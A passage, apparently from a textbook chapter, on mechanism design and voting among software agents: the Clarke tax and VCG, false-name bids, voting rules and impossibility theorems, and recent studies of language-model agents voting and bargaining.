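wᵢ(k*) − tᵢ = [wᵢ(k*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wⱼ(k*)] − maxₖ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wⱼ(k)

The last term contains only the other agents' bids, so agent *i* cannot affect it. The agent can affect the bracket only by changing which state wins. The voting rule picks the state that maximises Wᵢ(k) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wⱼ(k), and if agent *i* bids honestly, this sum equals the one in the bracket. The rule then makes the bracket as large as possible, whether or not the others bid honestly.

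An honest agent is never worse off than if it had abstained, but it can be worse off than if there had been no vote. Agent 5, for example, gets no compensation for living with a state that it values at −19. *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems* (Ephrati and Rosenschein, 1996) lists individual rationality among the tax's properties, but this holds only if an agent's alternative to voting is to let the others decide.

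The Clarke tax is a way to learn agents' preferences, but taxes can also steer agents whose preferences the designer already knows, as Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013) show in *Incentive engineering for Boolean games*. In their example, an agent can achieve its goal by either of two actions, one that costs 10 and also achieves another agent's goal, and one that is free and helps nobody else. A tax of more than 10 on the free action makes the helpful one cheaper. However, no tax in their model can make an agent give up its own goal.

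### A vote over stacks of blocks

Ephrati and Rosenschein apply the tax to the blocks world, a standard toy problem in planning research. Four blocks, R, G, B and W, stand in columns 1 to 4, and each move costs 1. Agent 1 wants G in column 3 and W in column 2. Agent 2 wants W on G and R on W. Agent 3 wants B on W and W in column 3. From the starting position, these goals take 2, 3 and 4 moves respectively, and each agent values its goal at the number of moves it takes.

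A program first generates the candidate states. It pools the six conditions in the agents' goals and looks for sets that can hold together but couldn't if any other condition were added. No set can put W in columns 2 and 3 at once, or both R and B directly on W. Each agent has at least one candidate that fully satisfies it. If two candidates are equally good for the agents, the program drops the one that takes more moves to reach.

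The agents can then value the candidate states in three ways. Under the all-or-nothing method, a state is worth the goal's full value if it satisfies the goal and nothing otherwise. Under partial satisfaction, a state that meets half of an agent's conditions is worth half the goal's value. Under future cost, a state is worth the goal's value minus the number of moves the agent would still need to reach the goal.

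The table gives the worths for agents 1, 2 and 3 in that order, followed by the total.

| State | Position of the blocks | Partial satisfaction | Future cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G in column 3; W in column 2 with R on it | 2, 1.5, 0 = 3.5 | 2, 0, −1 = 1 |
| 2 | G in column 3, W on G, R on W | 1, 3, 2 = 6 | 0, 3, 2 = 5 |
| 3 | G in column 3, W on G, nothing on W | 1, 1.5, 2 = 4.5 | 1, 2, 3 = **6** |
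| 4 | G in column 3, W on G, B on W | 1, 1.5, 4 = **6.5** | 0, 1, 4 = 5 |
| 5 | G in column 2, W on G, B on W | 1, 1.5, 2 = 4.5 | −2, 1, 1 = 0 |
| 6 | G in column 3; W in column 2 with B on it | 2, 0, 2 = 4 | 2, 0, 1 = 3 |

With all-or-nothing values, state 4 wins because agent 3 has the most valuable goal. Agent 3 pays 3 because state 2 would otherwise have won and given agent 2 its goal. Compromise is impossible under this method because a state that nearly satisfies everyone scores zero.

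With partial satisfaction, state 4 wins again, but agent 3 pays only 1.5, because without its vote state 2 would have beaten state 4 by 4 to 2.5. Counting partial satisfaction can be misleading. Agent 2 gives state 1 a worth of 1.5 because R is already on W, but it would have to take R off again to put W on G.

With future cost, state 3 wins, and it is one move away from every agent's goal. Nobody pays, because whichever agent is left out, state 3 is still among the best states for the other two. Without agent 1, states 2, 3 and 4 would tie at 5. Without agent 2, states 3 and 4 would tie at 4, and without agent 3, states 2 and 3 would tie at 3. Once the agents reach state 3, they can toss a coin to decide which of them completes its goal, much as in the semi-cooperative deals between delivery agents.

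However, the candidate rule, if applied strictly, would exclude state 3, because state 2 meets all the conditions that state 3 does and one more. The choice of candidates can therefore decide the result, and the proof of honesty covers only the vote among those candidates.

Ephrati and Rosenschein argue informally that an agent cannot gain by giving the generator a false goal. They also show that an agent can gain this way if the generator skips the vote and chooses the best state itself. Agent 1 could then claim that it also wants G on B and R on W. Its declared goal would describe state 1 exactly, so the generator would choose that state, and agent 1 would get a worth of 2 instead of 1.

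The agents must also fix in advance each one's share of the work of moving the blocks, for instance by dividing it equally. If higher bidders had to do more, agents would again bid too little. Agents could also exploit a rule that gives more work to those whose declared goals the chosen state satisfies, although such a rule might seem fairer. An agent could declare a goal far from the likely result, do little or no work, and still vote according to its real preferences.

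### Why the tax has to leave the group

If the agents share the tax among themselves, an agent can gain by lying. Suppose the three agents in the blocks world vote by future cost and split any tax equally. If agent 1 is honest, state 3 wins, there is no tax, and agent 1 gets 1. It can instead raise its bid for state 1 from 2 to 5 and lower its bid for state 3 from 1 to −2. The totals for the six states become 4, 5, 3, 5, 0 and 3. If state 2 wins the tie with state 4, agents 2 and 3 pay 2 each. State 2 is worth nothing to agent 1, but agent 1's third of the tax is 1.33, more than the 1 it gets by being honest.

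Discarding the tax money keeps the agents honest but can be expensive. In the five-agent example, the chosen state is worth a total of 29 to the agents, and they pay 21 in taxes. The outcome is not Pareto efficient, since letting a taxpayer keep its money would harm nobody. Ephrati and Rosenschein expect the waste to shrink as groups grow, because a single agent is then less likely to change the result.

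Their remedy is to divide the society into voting groups of agents with shared or conflicting interests, and have each taxed agent pay its tax to members of other groups. An agent could also pay by working towards an outsider's goal later, so the society would not need a common currency. But somebody would have to record the debts, and an agent might keep joining new groups to avoid paying them.

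It may also be hard to find outsiders to receive the tax. In an example with six agents, grouping them by the objects in their goals produces three groups, and grouping them by shared or conflicting subgoals produces four. If the agents' plans also matter, there are two groups. If the timing of moves matters too, all six agents belong to one group, which leaves no outsiders.

Changing the tax formula cannot solve the problem completely. The proof of honesty still works if a different function hᵢ of the other agents' bids replaces the first term of the tax. The resulting rules are called the Groves mechanisms. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) cites a result by Holmström that, when agents decide whether to build a shared project, these are the only mechanisms that are strategy-proof and always choose the option with the highest total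 worth.

A case with two agents shows why their payments can't always add up to zero. The agents decide whether to act, and acting is worth some amount between −1 and 1 to each. Doing nothing is worth 0. The two payments add up to h₁ + h₂ minus the total worth of the chosen option, where h₁ depends only on agent 2's bid and h₂ only on agent 1's. To balance the budget, h₁ + h₂ must equal that total worth in every case:

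- If both bid 1, they act and h₁(1) + h₂(1) = 2.
- If both bid −1, they do nothing and h₁(−1) + h₂(−1) = 0.
- If one bids 1 and the other −1, the total is 0, so h₁(−1) + h₂(1) = 0 and h₁(1) + h₂(−1) = 0.

The first two equations together imply that the four terms add up to 2, and the last two imply that the same terms add up to 0, so no choice of h₁ and h₂ can satisfy all four equations. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) credits the general result to Green and Laffont (1979). Paying outsiders avoids this problem only because they have no stake in the vote.

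### Giving most of the money back

A rebate does not affect an agent's honesty if it depends only on the other agents' bids. In Ruggiero Cavallo's scheme, as Guo describes it, each of *n* agents receives 1/*n* of the smallest total payment possible given the others' bids. Suppose three agents bid 9, 6 and 1 for an item in a second-price auction with no seller. The winner pays 6. The two highest bidders each receive a third of 1, and the lowest bidder receives a third of 6, so the agents recover 2.67 of the 6. As the number of bidders grows, the guaranteed share of the possible gains approaches 100 per cent.

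Shared projects are harder because the decision depends on the sum of all bids. The ideal rebate would depend on how far this sum falls short of the project's cost, but an agent's rebate can't depend on its own bid. Guo instead substitutes bids drawn from the other agents and averages over the draws. The mechanism then estimates the error this introduces, the error in that estimate, and so on. A small surcharge covers any remaining error, so there is never a deficit.

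Guo proved that, as the number of agents *n* grows, their share of the best possible total utility approaches 1 even in the worst case, settling a question that had been open since 2012. The previous guarantee for arbitrary values approached only 1/2. But the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to 1/log log *n*, and log log *n* rises only from about 1.9 to 3.0 as a group grows from a thousand agents to a billion. The result also doesn't require that every agent gain from taking part.

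*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) describes a mechanism that returns all the money by making the agents uncertain about which payment rule will apply. With the same bids of 9, 6 and 1, one rule has the winner pay 6 and gives 3 to each loser, while under the other nobody pays anything. The designer publishes both rules beforehand, and an outside event selects one after the bidding. Every bidder's worst case is the payment it would make in an ordinary second-price auction, so a bidder that considers only its worst case has no reason to lie.

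It has little reason to be honest either. If the bidder with a value of 6 bids 8, it gets 4 instead of 3 under the first rule and still gets nothing under the second. Odahara acknowledges that a lie can leave the worst case unchanged and improve every other case. The method also fails if bidders know the exact probability of each rule, unless the original payments already balanced. It therefore suits very cautious agents better than the expected-utility maximisers that most software designs assume.

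### The general mechanism and its costs

The Clarke tax is one of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms, which choose the outcome with the highest total worth and charge each agent for the loss it causes the others. The second-price auction is the case in which each possible outcome is a different winner.

In *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li (2026) apply VCG to planning agents that work for a retailer and its suppliers. In their example, the retailer wants 40 units delivered to one warehouse and 60 to another, which costs the retailer $220 and the supplier $610. Sending 10 to the first and 90 to the second raises the retailer's cost to $250 but lowers the supplier's to $460, saving $120 in total.

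Under VCG, the supplier pays $30 to cover the retailer's extra cost. By the same formula, the retailer should receive $150, the amount its agreement saves the supplier. An independent operator would therefore run a $120 deficit. The retailer avoids this by running the mechanism itself, but the supplier then keeps the whole gain. The retailer can take part of it by adding a fixed fee, such as $50, without changing which plan is best. A fee above $120 would drive the supplier away, and the retailer doesn't know this limit in advance. Honesty is the supplier's best strategy, but the retailer could also take a share by exaggerating its own costs, as Bergemann and colleagues discuss, although this can lead to a worse plan.

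VCG also requires a lot of computation. The mechanism has to find the best outcome once with all the agents, then once more for each agent whose payment it calculates, leaving that agent out. Even one search can be hard if the outcomes are complete plans.

Agents must also reveal how much they value each outcome, which a company may not want its competitors to know. Bergemann and colleagues let a supplier submit a program that answers questions about its preferred plan at given prices, instead of handing over its full cost data. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996) also look for ways to reach agreement when agents reveal only part of their preferences and nobody has listed the options beforehand.

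A central vote counter sees all the bids and can become a bottleneck. *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* (1993) presents voting schemes that spread the counting among the agents. This makes the system more reliable, and fewer agents learn how any given agent voted.

Bids in money also favour agents with rich owners. Pivato (2011) argues in *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods* that the Clarke tax gives wealthier voters disproportionate influence. The paper proposes combining a tax based on chance with separate treatment of different wealth groups.

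The proof of honesty applies to only one agent at a time, so it does not cover collusion. In the five-agent example, agents 2 and 4 both want state 3 and pay 12 and 9. If each adds 20 to its bid for state 3, that state would still win if either agent abstained. Neither agent changes the result alone, so neither pays anything. In auctions, colluding bidders can instead bid low. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example in which two bidders should pay 8 each for different items. If neither bids on the other's item, both pay nothing.

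### One agent under several names

Collusion normally takes at least two parties, but on a network one agent can pose as several. Agent 2 in the five-agent vote could register twice and submit its honest bid under both names. State 3 would then win even if either bid were removed, so agent 2's tax would fall from 12 to 0.

Yokoo and colleagues studied such false-name bids in combinatorial auctions, which sell several goods at once and accept bids on packages. Suppose an agent values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival offers 12 for the pair and nothing for either good alone. If the agent bids under its own name, it wins both goods and pays 12. If it uses two names and bids 7 for a different good under each, it pays 5 for each good, which is the 12 the rival loses minus the 7 the other name gains. The agent then pays 10 in total and saves 2.

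The goods can also go to the bidder who values them less. If each good is worth only 5.5 to the agent, the rival should get both, since the pair is worth 12 to the rival and 11 to the agent. But the agent can still win both by bidding 7 under each of two names, and it then pays 10 and gains 1.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no combinatorial auction can be both efficient and safe from false names. For example, suppose that two bidders each want a different good and value it at 7, while a rival offers 12 for the pair. The two small bidders should win. Either of them would also win with a value just above 5, and an auction cannot charge a bidder more than its declared value. The auction can therefore charge each of them at most about 5, since otherwise a bidder would gain by understating its value. An agent that wants both goods could pose as these two bidders, so the auction cannot charge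 it more than about 10 under its own name. But then an agent that values each good at 5.5 would gain by claiming that each was worth 7, even without a false name.

VCG is safe from false names if an additional bidder always adds less to the total worth when more bidders are present. That condition fails here. A small bidder adds nothing when the rival is the only other bidder, because the rival's 12 still wins, but adds 2 when the other small bidder is also present. The condition holds for identical units if no bidder values an extra unit more than the one before. But *VCG Under Sybil (False-Name) Attacks* notes that VCG can fail with as few as two identical items if each bidder wants only one particular package.

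Designers can give up some efficiency to prevent the fraud. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents an auction in which bidders do best by bidding honestly under one name. The auction doesn't guarantee the most valuable allocation, but in simulations it did better than always selling everything as one package.

For simpler sales, *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (2024) shows that the second-price auction is the only mechanism that treats bidders alike, sells everything that somebody wants, and makes it best for bidders to bid their true values under a single name. First-price auctions also give bidders no reason to add names, as *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) explains, but they do give bidders a reason to bid less than their true values. In a clinching auction, the price rises and bidders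 secure units as their rivals' demand falls. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (2026) proves that, in a class of these auctions, a bidder with a limited budget cannot gain by splitting its demand among several names.

Another approach is to make names expensive. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) points out that creating a new cryptographic identity costs almost nothing, and examines what costs would deter an agent from using several. In the two-good example, the agent pays 12 under its own name. If it instead bid 12 for a different good under each of two names, each name would pay 12 − 12 = 0, and the agent would save the full 12 rather than 2. A second name would therefore have to cost at least 12 to remove the incentive. If all the values were a thousand times as high, it would have to cost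 at least 12,000, and honest newcomers might have to pay that too.

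## Agents choosing one joint action by ballot

The Clarke tax requires payments, and many groups would rather keep money out of their decisions. Suppose thirteen friends ask their agents to agree on a holiday destination, and none of them wants the choice to go to whoever can bid most. Their agents can submit rankings instead, and a voting rule agreed in advance uses these to select one destination. All the friends go to the same place, so the agents cannot divide the result as the postmen divided their letters.

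### Five ways to count the same ballots

The agents could agree on any of these rules:

- **Plurality:** each agent gives one point to its first choice, and the option with the most points wins.
- **Borda:** with *m* options, an agent gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second and so on down to 0 for its last.
- **Approval:** each agent names all the options it finds acceptable, and each of them gets a point.
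- **Instant runoff:** the counter drops the option with the fewest first choices, passes its ballots to the next remaining option on each, and repeats this until one option is left.
- **Copeland:** the counter compares every pair of options by majority vote. An option gets a point for each pair it wins and half a point for each tie.

If options tie, the one that comes first in the alphabet wins, so in an instant runoff the later one drops out. Suppose the thirteen agents rank four destinations as follows.

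| Number of agents | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C | D | B |
| 2 | A | D | B | C |
| 4 | B | D | C | A |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |

The five rules produce four different winners.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 6, B 4, C 3, D 0 | A |
| Instant runoff | D drops out, then C; B beats A by 7 to 6 | B |
| Copeland | C 3, D 2, B 1, A 0 | C |
| Borda | D 22, C 21, A 18, B 17 | D |
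| Approval, two options each | D 9, C 7, A 6, B 4 | D |

Seven of the thirteen agents rank A last, but A wins under plurality because those seven split their votes. C is a Condorcet winner, meaning it would beat every other destination head-to-head, but instant runoff eliminates it because too few agents rank it first. No agent ranks D first or last. The approval result also depends on how many destinations each agent approves. If each approved only its favourite, A would win, as under plurality.

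All these ballots are honest, so the disagreement comes entirely from the rules. The friends have to decide what kind of compromise they want before they can say which destination is best for the group.

### How a false ballot can pay

With three options, the Borda rule gives 2 points to an agent's first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third. Suppose one agent ranks the options A, B, C and two agents rank them B, A, C. B wins by 5 points to 4. If the first agent instead reports A, C, B, it takes a point from B and gives it to C, which has no chance of winning. A and B now have 4 points each and A wins the tie, so the agent gets its favourite by falsely ranking its second choice last.

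This tactic, called burying, can backfire badly when several agents use it. Suppose two agents rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and a fifth ranks them C, A, B. With honest ballots, A has 7 points, B has 6 and C has 2. If both of B's supporters bury A, B wins with 6 points to 5 for A and 4 for C. If one of A's supporters then buries B, all three options have 5 points and A wins the tie. But if both of A's supporters bury B, C wins with 6 points, although four of the five agents rank it last. The agents vote simultaneously, so neither of A's supporters knows whether the other will bury B.

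Under other rules, agents can gain by misreporting their preferences in other ways. In the thirteen-agent vote under plurality, the three agents that prefer C could vote for B instead, and B would beat A by 7 to 6. Under approval voting, the same three could stop approving D, and C would win by 7 to 6. Under instant runoff, two of the four agents that rank B last could move C to the top of their ballots. A and B would then tie for the fewest first choices, B would drop out, and C would beat A by 9 to 4.

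Nokia's *Designing fair elections for intelligent agents* gives an example in which instant runoff leaves no voter with a reason to lie, but notes that such a reason can return if the voters' preferences change.

### Two impossibility theorems

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a ranking for the group. He wanted it to meet three conditions:

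- If every agent prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each agent orders those two.
- No single agent's ranking always determines the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule can do this when there are three or more options. Borda fails the second condition. In the three-agent example, the first agent kept A above B and moved only C, yet B lost its lead over A. The agent gained by lying because Borda's ordering of A and B depended on where it ranked C.

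Agents that need one joint action only have to choose a winner, but Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that this is no easier than producing a full group ranking. Their theorem concerns rules that assign exactly one winner to every possible combination of strict rankings. If there are at least three options, every option can win, and no agent can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular agent's first choice always wins.

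A proof by Philip Reny (2001) runs roughly as follows. Take any rule that meets the theorem's conditions.

1. **A winner keeps winning if it loses no ground.** Suppose *x* wins, and an agent changes its ballot without moving any option from below *x* to above it. If some *y* now won, one of the two ballots would be a profitable lie. If *y* was above *x* on the old ballot, an agent with those preferences would gain by submitting the new one. If *y* was below *x*, it still is, and an agent with the new preferences would gain by submitting the old one.
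2. **The group respects unanimity.** Every option *x* wins for some set of ballots. By step 1, it still wins if every agent moves it to the top, and the order of the other options then makes no difference. It follows that *y* can never win if everybody prefers *x* to it. If *y* did win, it would go on winning after every agent moved *x* to the top, but then *x* has to win.
3. **One agent is pivotal.** Start with ballots that all have *a* first and *b* last, so *a* wins. Let the agents move *b* to the top one after another. By step 1, each move either leaves *a* the winner or makes *b* the winner, and *b* must win by the end. Call the agent whose move changes the result agent *k*.
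4. **Agent *k* can make *a* win with little support.** Return to the moment before the change and let *k* rank *a* first and *b* second. By step 1, *a* still wins even if the agents before *k* move *a* to the bottom and those after *k* move it down to just above *b*. Only *b* could have replaced it, and then *b* would also have won before *a* moved down.
5. **A third option removes the last support.** Rearrange the ballots so that *k* ranks *a*, *c*, *b* at the top, the agents before *k* end with *c*, *b*, *a*, and those after *k* end with *c*, *a*, *b*. Nothing has overtaken *a*, so it wins. Now let the agents after *k* swap *a* and *b*. Only *b* could benefit, but everybody prefers *c* to *b*, so *b* cannot win. Therefore *a* wins although everyone except *k* ranks it last, and by step 1 it wins whenever *k* ranks it first.

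The same argument works for every option. Two different agents could not both have this power, since they might have different favourites, so *k* has it for every option and is a dictator.

Step 5 needs a third option, *c*, so the proof doesn't cover votes between two options, where ordinary majority voting is strategy-proof. The theorem also doesn't show how often an agent can gain by lying or how hard it is to find a lie that works. It assumes that agents may rank the outcomes in any order, so it doesn't apply to the Clarke tax, where every agent prefers to pay less for any given plan.

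### Meeting times and the median

Some decisions rule out many rankings. When agents are choosing a meeting time, for example, each may have an ideal time, called its peak, and prefer the nearer of any two times on the same side of that peak. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works well with them.

Suppose five agents scheduling a meeting have peaks at 9:00, 10:00, 11:00, 14:00 and 16:00. Each reports its peak, and the rule picks the median, 11:00. The agents that want 14:00 and 16:00 would prefer a later meeting, but neither can get one by misreporting. Any report of 11:00 or later leaves the median unchanged, and an earlier report makes the meeting earlier. Likewise, the agents that want 9:00 and 10:00 cannot make the meeting earlier, and the agent that wants 11:00 already has its preferred time. The same reasoning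 applies whatever the other agents report, so honesty is a dominant strategy for all five.

The rule would lose this property if it used the average instead of the median. With honest reports the average is 12:00, but the agent that wants 14:00 could move it to 14:00 by claiming to want midnight.

The median is also a Condorcet winner. The agents at 11:00, 14:00 and 16:00 vote for it over any earlier time, and those at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00 vote for it over any later time. If the number of agents is even, they can agree to take the earlier of the two middle peaks. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a designer can add fixed votes, belonging to no agent, to favour some times without giving up honesty. For example, two fixed votes for 9:00 would move this meeting to 10:00.

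Real calendars often violate the assumption. Suppose the agent that wants 9:00 has a standing appointment at 11:00 and would rather meet at 14:00 than at 11:00. If it reports 16:00, the median moves from 11:00 to 14:00, and the agent gets a time it prefers by lying. Holiday destinations are harder still because they differ in price, climate and distance, and the friends may not agree on how to order them along a line. The median rule is better suited to choosing a thermostat setting or a shared budget than to choosing among thirteen people's favourite cities.

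### Letting chance decide

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that the ballots fully determine the winner. If chance may play a part, the agents can use random dictatorship, which draws one agent at random and adopts its first choice. No agent can gain by lying, because its ballot matters only if it is drawn. In the thirteen-agent vote, this rule would choose A with a probability of 46 per cent, B with 31 per cent and C with 23 per cent. A, the most likely destination, is the one that most of the group likes least, and D, the compromise, has no chance of being chosen.

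Another honest lottery draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. It would choose C half the time, D a third of the time, B a sixth of the time and A never. This suits the thirteen friends much better, but the draw can pick two options that everybody considers worse than one that was left out.

Gibbard proved in 1977 that a strategy-proof rule that uses chance can only be a mixture of rules in which a single agent's ballot decides and rules under which only two options can win. If the group also requires that an option never win when there is another that every agent prefers, only random dictatorship remains, with equal or unequal chances of each agent being drawn. The agents must trust whoever makes the draw, as bidders must trust the auctioneer in a second-price auction.

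### Lies that are hard to find

A voting rule that can be manipulated in theory may still be safe in practice if agents cannot work out which false ballot to cast. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed this defence in 1989. They first showed that it fails for several common rules, including plurality and Borda, because a simple procedure finds a successful false ballot whenever one exists. The agent puts the option it is trying to elect at the top of its ballot. It then fills each lower place with any remaining option that can go there without overtaking the intended winner. If no remaining option can fill a place this way, no ballot will elect the intended winner.

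In the three-agent Borda example, the first agent puts A at the top, which gives A 4 points. B already has 4 points from the other agents, so ranking it second would give it 5 and the win. C can safely go second. The procedure produces the ballot A, C, B after two checks.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick also found a rule, a version of Copeland with elaborate tie-breaking, for which finding the lie is NP-hard. Roughly speaking, no known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the computing time growing extremely fast as the cases get larger. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for instant runoff in 1991. Counting the ballots remains easy under both rules, so the difficulty doesn't affect honest agents.

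Making manipulation hard to compute protects a vote only if there are many options. Five options have only 120 possible rankings, and an agent that knows the others' ballots can try them all. Ten options have about 3.6 million, which a program can still search easily. A holiday shortlist therefore has too few options for this defence to work. It might help agents that vote on thousands of possible schedules, but honest agents would also struggle to rank that many.

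NP-hardness also concerns only the worst cases. Toby Walsh tested instant runoff on random and real elections and reported in 2010 that in almost all of them a program could quickly find a successful lie or prove that none existed. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz proved a related result for any rule that differs substantially from all the strategy-proof ones. If voters' rankings are random, the probability that somebody can gain by lying may shrink as the election grows, but no faster than a polynomial. Opportunities to lie are therefore common enough to find without an astronomically long search.

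Defenders of the idea can reply that random rankings are a poor model of real groups, and that the search assumes full knowledge of the other ballots. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, a 2024 paper by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, examines manipulation without that knowledge. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, under eight voting rules. Each network received one voter's utilities and a limited summary of the other voters' preferences, such as the number of first choices for each candidate or a table of who would beat whom. It then chose a ranking to submit. The researchers measured the voter's average gain over honest voting.

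Borda was easy to exploit, and even fairly small networks learned to do so from the table of head-to-head winners alone. Instant runoff was much harder to exploit, although an ideal manipulator with full information gains more from lying under it than under some other rules. The hardest rules to manipulate overall were two Condorcet methods, Minimax and Split Cycle. Minimax chooses the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. When the voters' preferences came from positions on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks could not profitably manipulate either rule.

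The results also count against the worst-case argument. Nanson's method, which repeatedly drops candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate. The networks still learned to manipulate it profitably under two of the three models of voters' preferences, since they could gain on average without solving every case.

Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, had reached a similar ranking with a different method. His simulations estimated how often some group of voters could gain by voting strategically together. Instant runoff was the least vulnerable of the eight rules he studied, and Borda and approval were among the most vulnerable.

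Limited information protects less well against manipulation among software agents than among strangers at a polling station, because the same thirteen agents may plan a holiday every year and remember each other's ballots. They might also exchange provisional votes before the final count. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) studies voters who treat a poll as only approximately right and revise their ballots over several rounds. Holliday and colleagues studied only a single manipulator among honest voters. They leave open what happens when every voter lies, which led to a bad outcome in the five-agent Borda vote above.

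A designer could also accept some manipulation. In *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, Laiho (2026) argues that the moral objection to strategic voting is disputable, so a measure of manipulability doesn't settle which rule to adopt. For agents, the practical objections may be stronger. Lying hides information the group needs to find a good compromise, and it favors principals who can afford a cleverer agent.

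### Do language models vote strategically?

Early work on LLM agents as voters found more basic problems. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 with people in a voting experiment and found that the models' choices shifted with the voting method and the order of the options. *Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) studied models that stand in for human voters and concluded that fair voting rules can withstand many of the models' biases and inconsistencies.

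A test for strategic voting must distinguish deliberate lies from mistakes, since either can produce an unusual ballot. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) presents such a test, with 600 elections under plurality, Borda, approval, instant runoff and Copeland. Each election has five voters and three to five options. The model plays one voter and receives its own true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties. A program tries every ballot the model could submit and records which ones would improve the result for the model. A dishonest ballot can do so in only half of the elections.

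Each election is presented with four different prompts. The first tells the model to vote according to its true preferences, and the second tells it to get the best winner it can. The third reminds it that honest voting matters for collective decisions, and the fourth casts it as an expert in voting theory. Comparing the results should show whether a model that votes honestly is unwilling to misreport its preferences or can't work out which false ballot would help it.

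The 2026 paper reports calibration baselines but no model scores. The baselines include an honest voter, which never exploits a chance to gain by lying, and a perfect strategist, which always does. A voter that submits a random valid ballot improves its result in 22 per cent of the elections where a lie can help. This rate is 13 per cent under Borda and 30 per cent under instant runoff, so a model could appear better at manipulating instant runoff than Borda through luck alone. The random voter also submits a false ballot in 93 per cent of the elections where no lie can help.

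Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) observed models changing their votes in *PoliticalSim*. They gave 100 simulated voters a choice of seven parties, announced the totals, and let everyone vote again. They calculated the effective number of candidates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. Three candidates with equal shares give a value of 3, and the value falls as votes concentrate on fewer candidates. Political scientists expect about two serious candidates in a plurality election, because supporters of candidates with no chance switch to one who could win. Supporters of small parties have less reason to switch under proportional representation, which the study simulated with five seats.

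| Model | Plurality, before and after the poll | Proportional representation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.89, 2.45 | 2.99, 2.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.61, 1.48 | 4.84, 2.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.22, 2.27 | 4.40, 2.20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.59, 1.80 | 2.95, 2.15 |

The plurality figures may not reflect strategic voting, although they resemble it. The plurality prompt discussed wasted votes, allowed strategic voting and named the likely winner. Votes concentrated almost as much under proportional representation, where the prompt named no likely winners and the incentive was weaker. Llama's value of 1.48 also means many voters backed one leader, whereas strategic voters would have kept a second contender in the race. The models may simply have followed the crowd. Vote shares also can't show whether any voter gained by switching.

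The evidence that agents can benefit from lying is clearer in a related problem, matching agents to partners. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that knew everyone's preferences got better partners by misreporting their own under a manipulable rule.

### The power to propose

Many committees vote yes or no on a single proposal. When the only possible results are the proposal and a known fallback, an agent can't gain by voting against its own preference. Strategy matters instead in determining which proposal reaches the vote.

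In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each working for a different group. One representative chose a single proposal, and all three voted on it. GPT-4.1 played twelve games with conflicting interests, twice under majority rule and twice under unanimity. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and each of the 15 left at least one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two of 24 passed, and both benefited all three groups.

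Unanimity protected the minority but wasted most of the possible gains. Ali looked for the reason in a later set of 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, all under unanimity. One game offered these plans, with payoffs in points for each group.

| Plan | Proposer | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second group | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Actually proposed | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
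| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The proposer tried to get 77 points, but the second representative voted no, so everyone got the fallback. A proposer that reasoned one step ahead would have predicted the veto and offered the last plan, which was worth 16 points more to its own group than the fallback.

In all 60 games, the representative whose group stood to lose had asked for a plan that benefited every group. Proposers who saw the payoffs, this request and a reminder that three votes were necessary reached such an agreement in only 6 games. When they also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, they did so in 31 games. The voters made no mistakes, approving all 37 proposals that helped every group, while the representative whose group stood to lose vetoed all 83 that would have cost its group points.

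The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have found one about half the time. Automatically putting the request to the vote would have placed such a plan on the ballot in all 60 games. Letting every agent put a plan on the ballot may therefore be more useful than improving the proposer's display.

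In *RoundTable*, Cho, Shu and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off between protection and total gain with an older model, GPT-4o-mini. Three agents with different tastes repeatedly proposed and voted on ways to share three goods. After ten rounds, the agents had achieved 48 per cent of the highest possible total utility under unanimity, against 77 to 80 per cent under five other rules, including majority, plurality and ranked voting. But the worst-off agent averaged 88 per cent of the best-off agent's utility under unanimity, and only 58 to 67 per cent under the other rules. Under unanimity, the agents kept the existing division in 93 per cent of rounds, since any one of them could block a change.

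### Who chooses the rule

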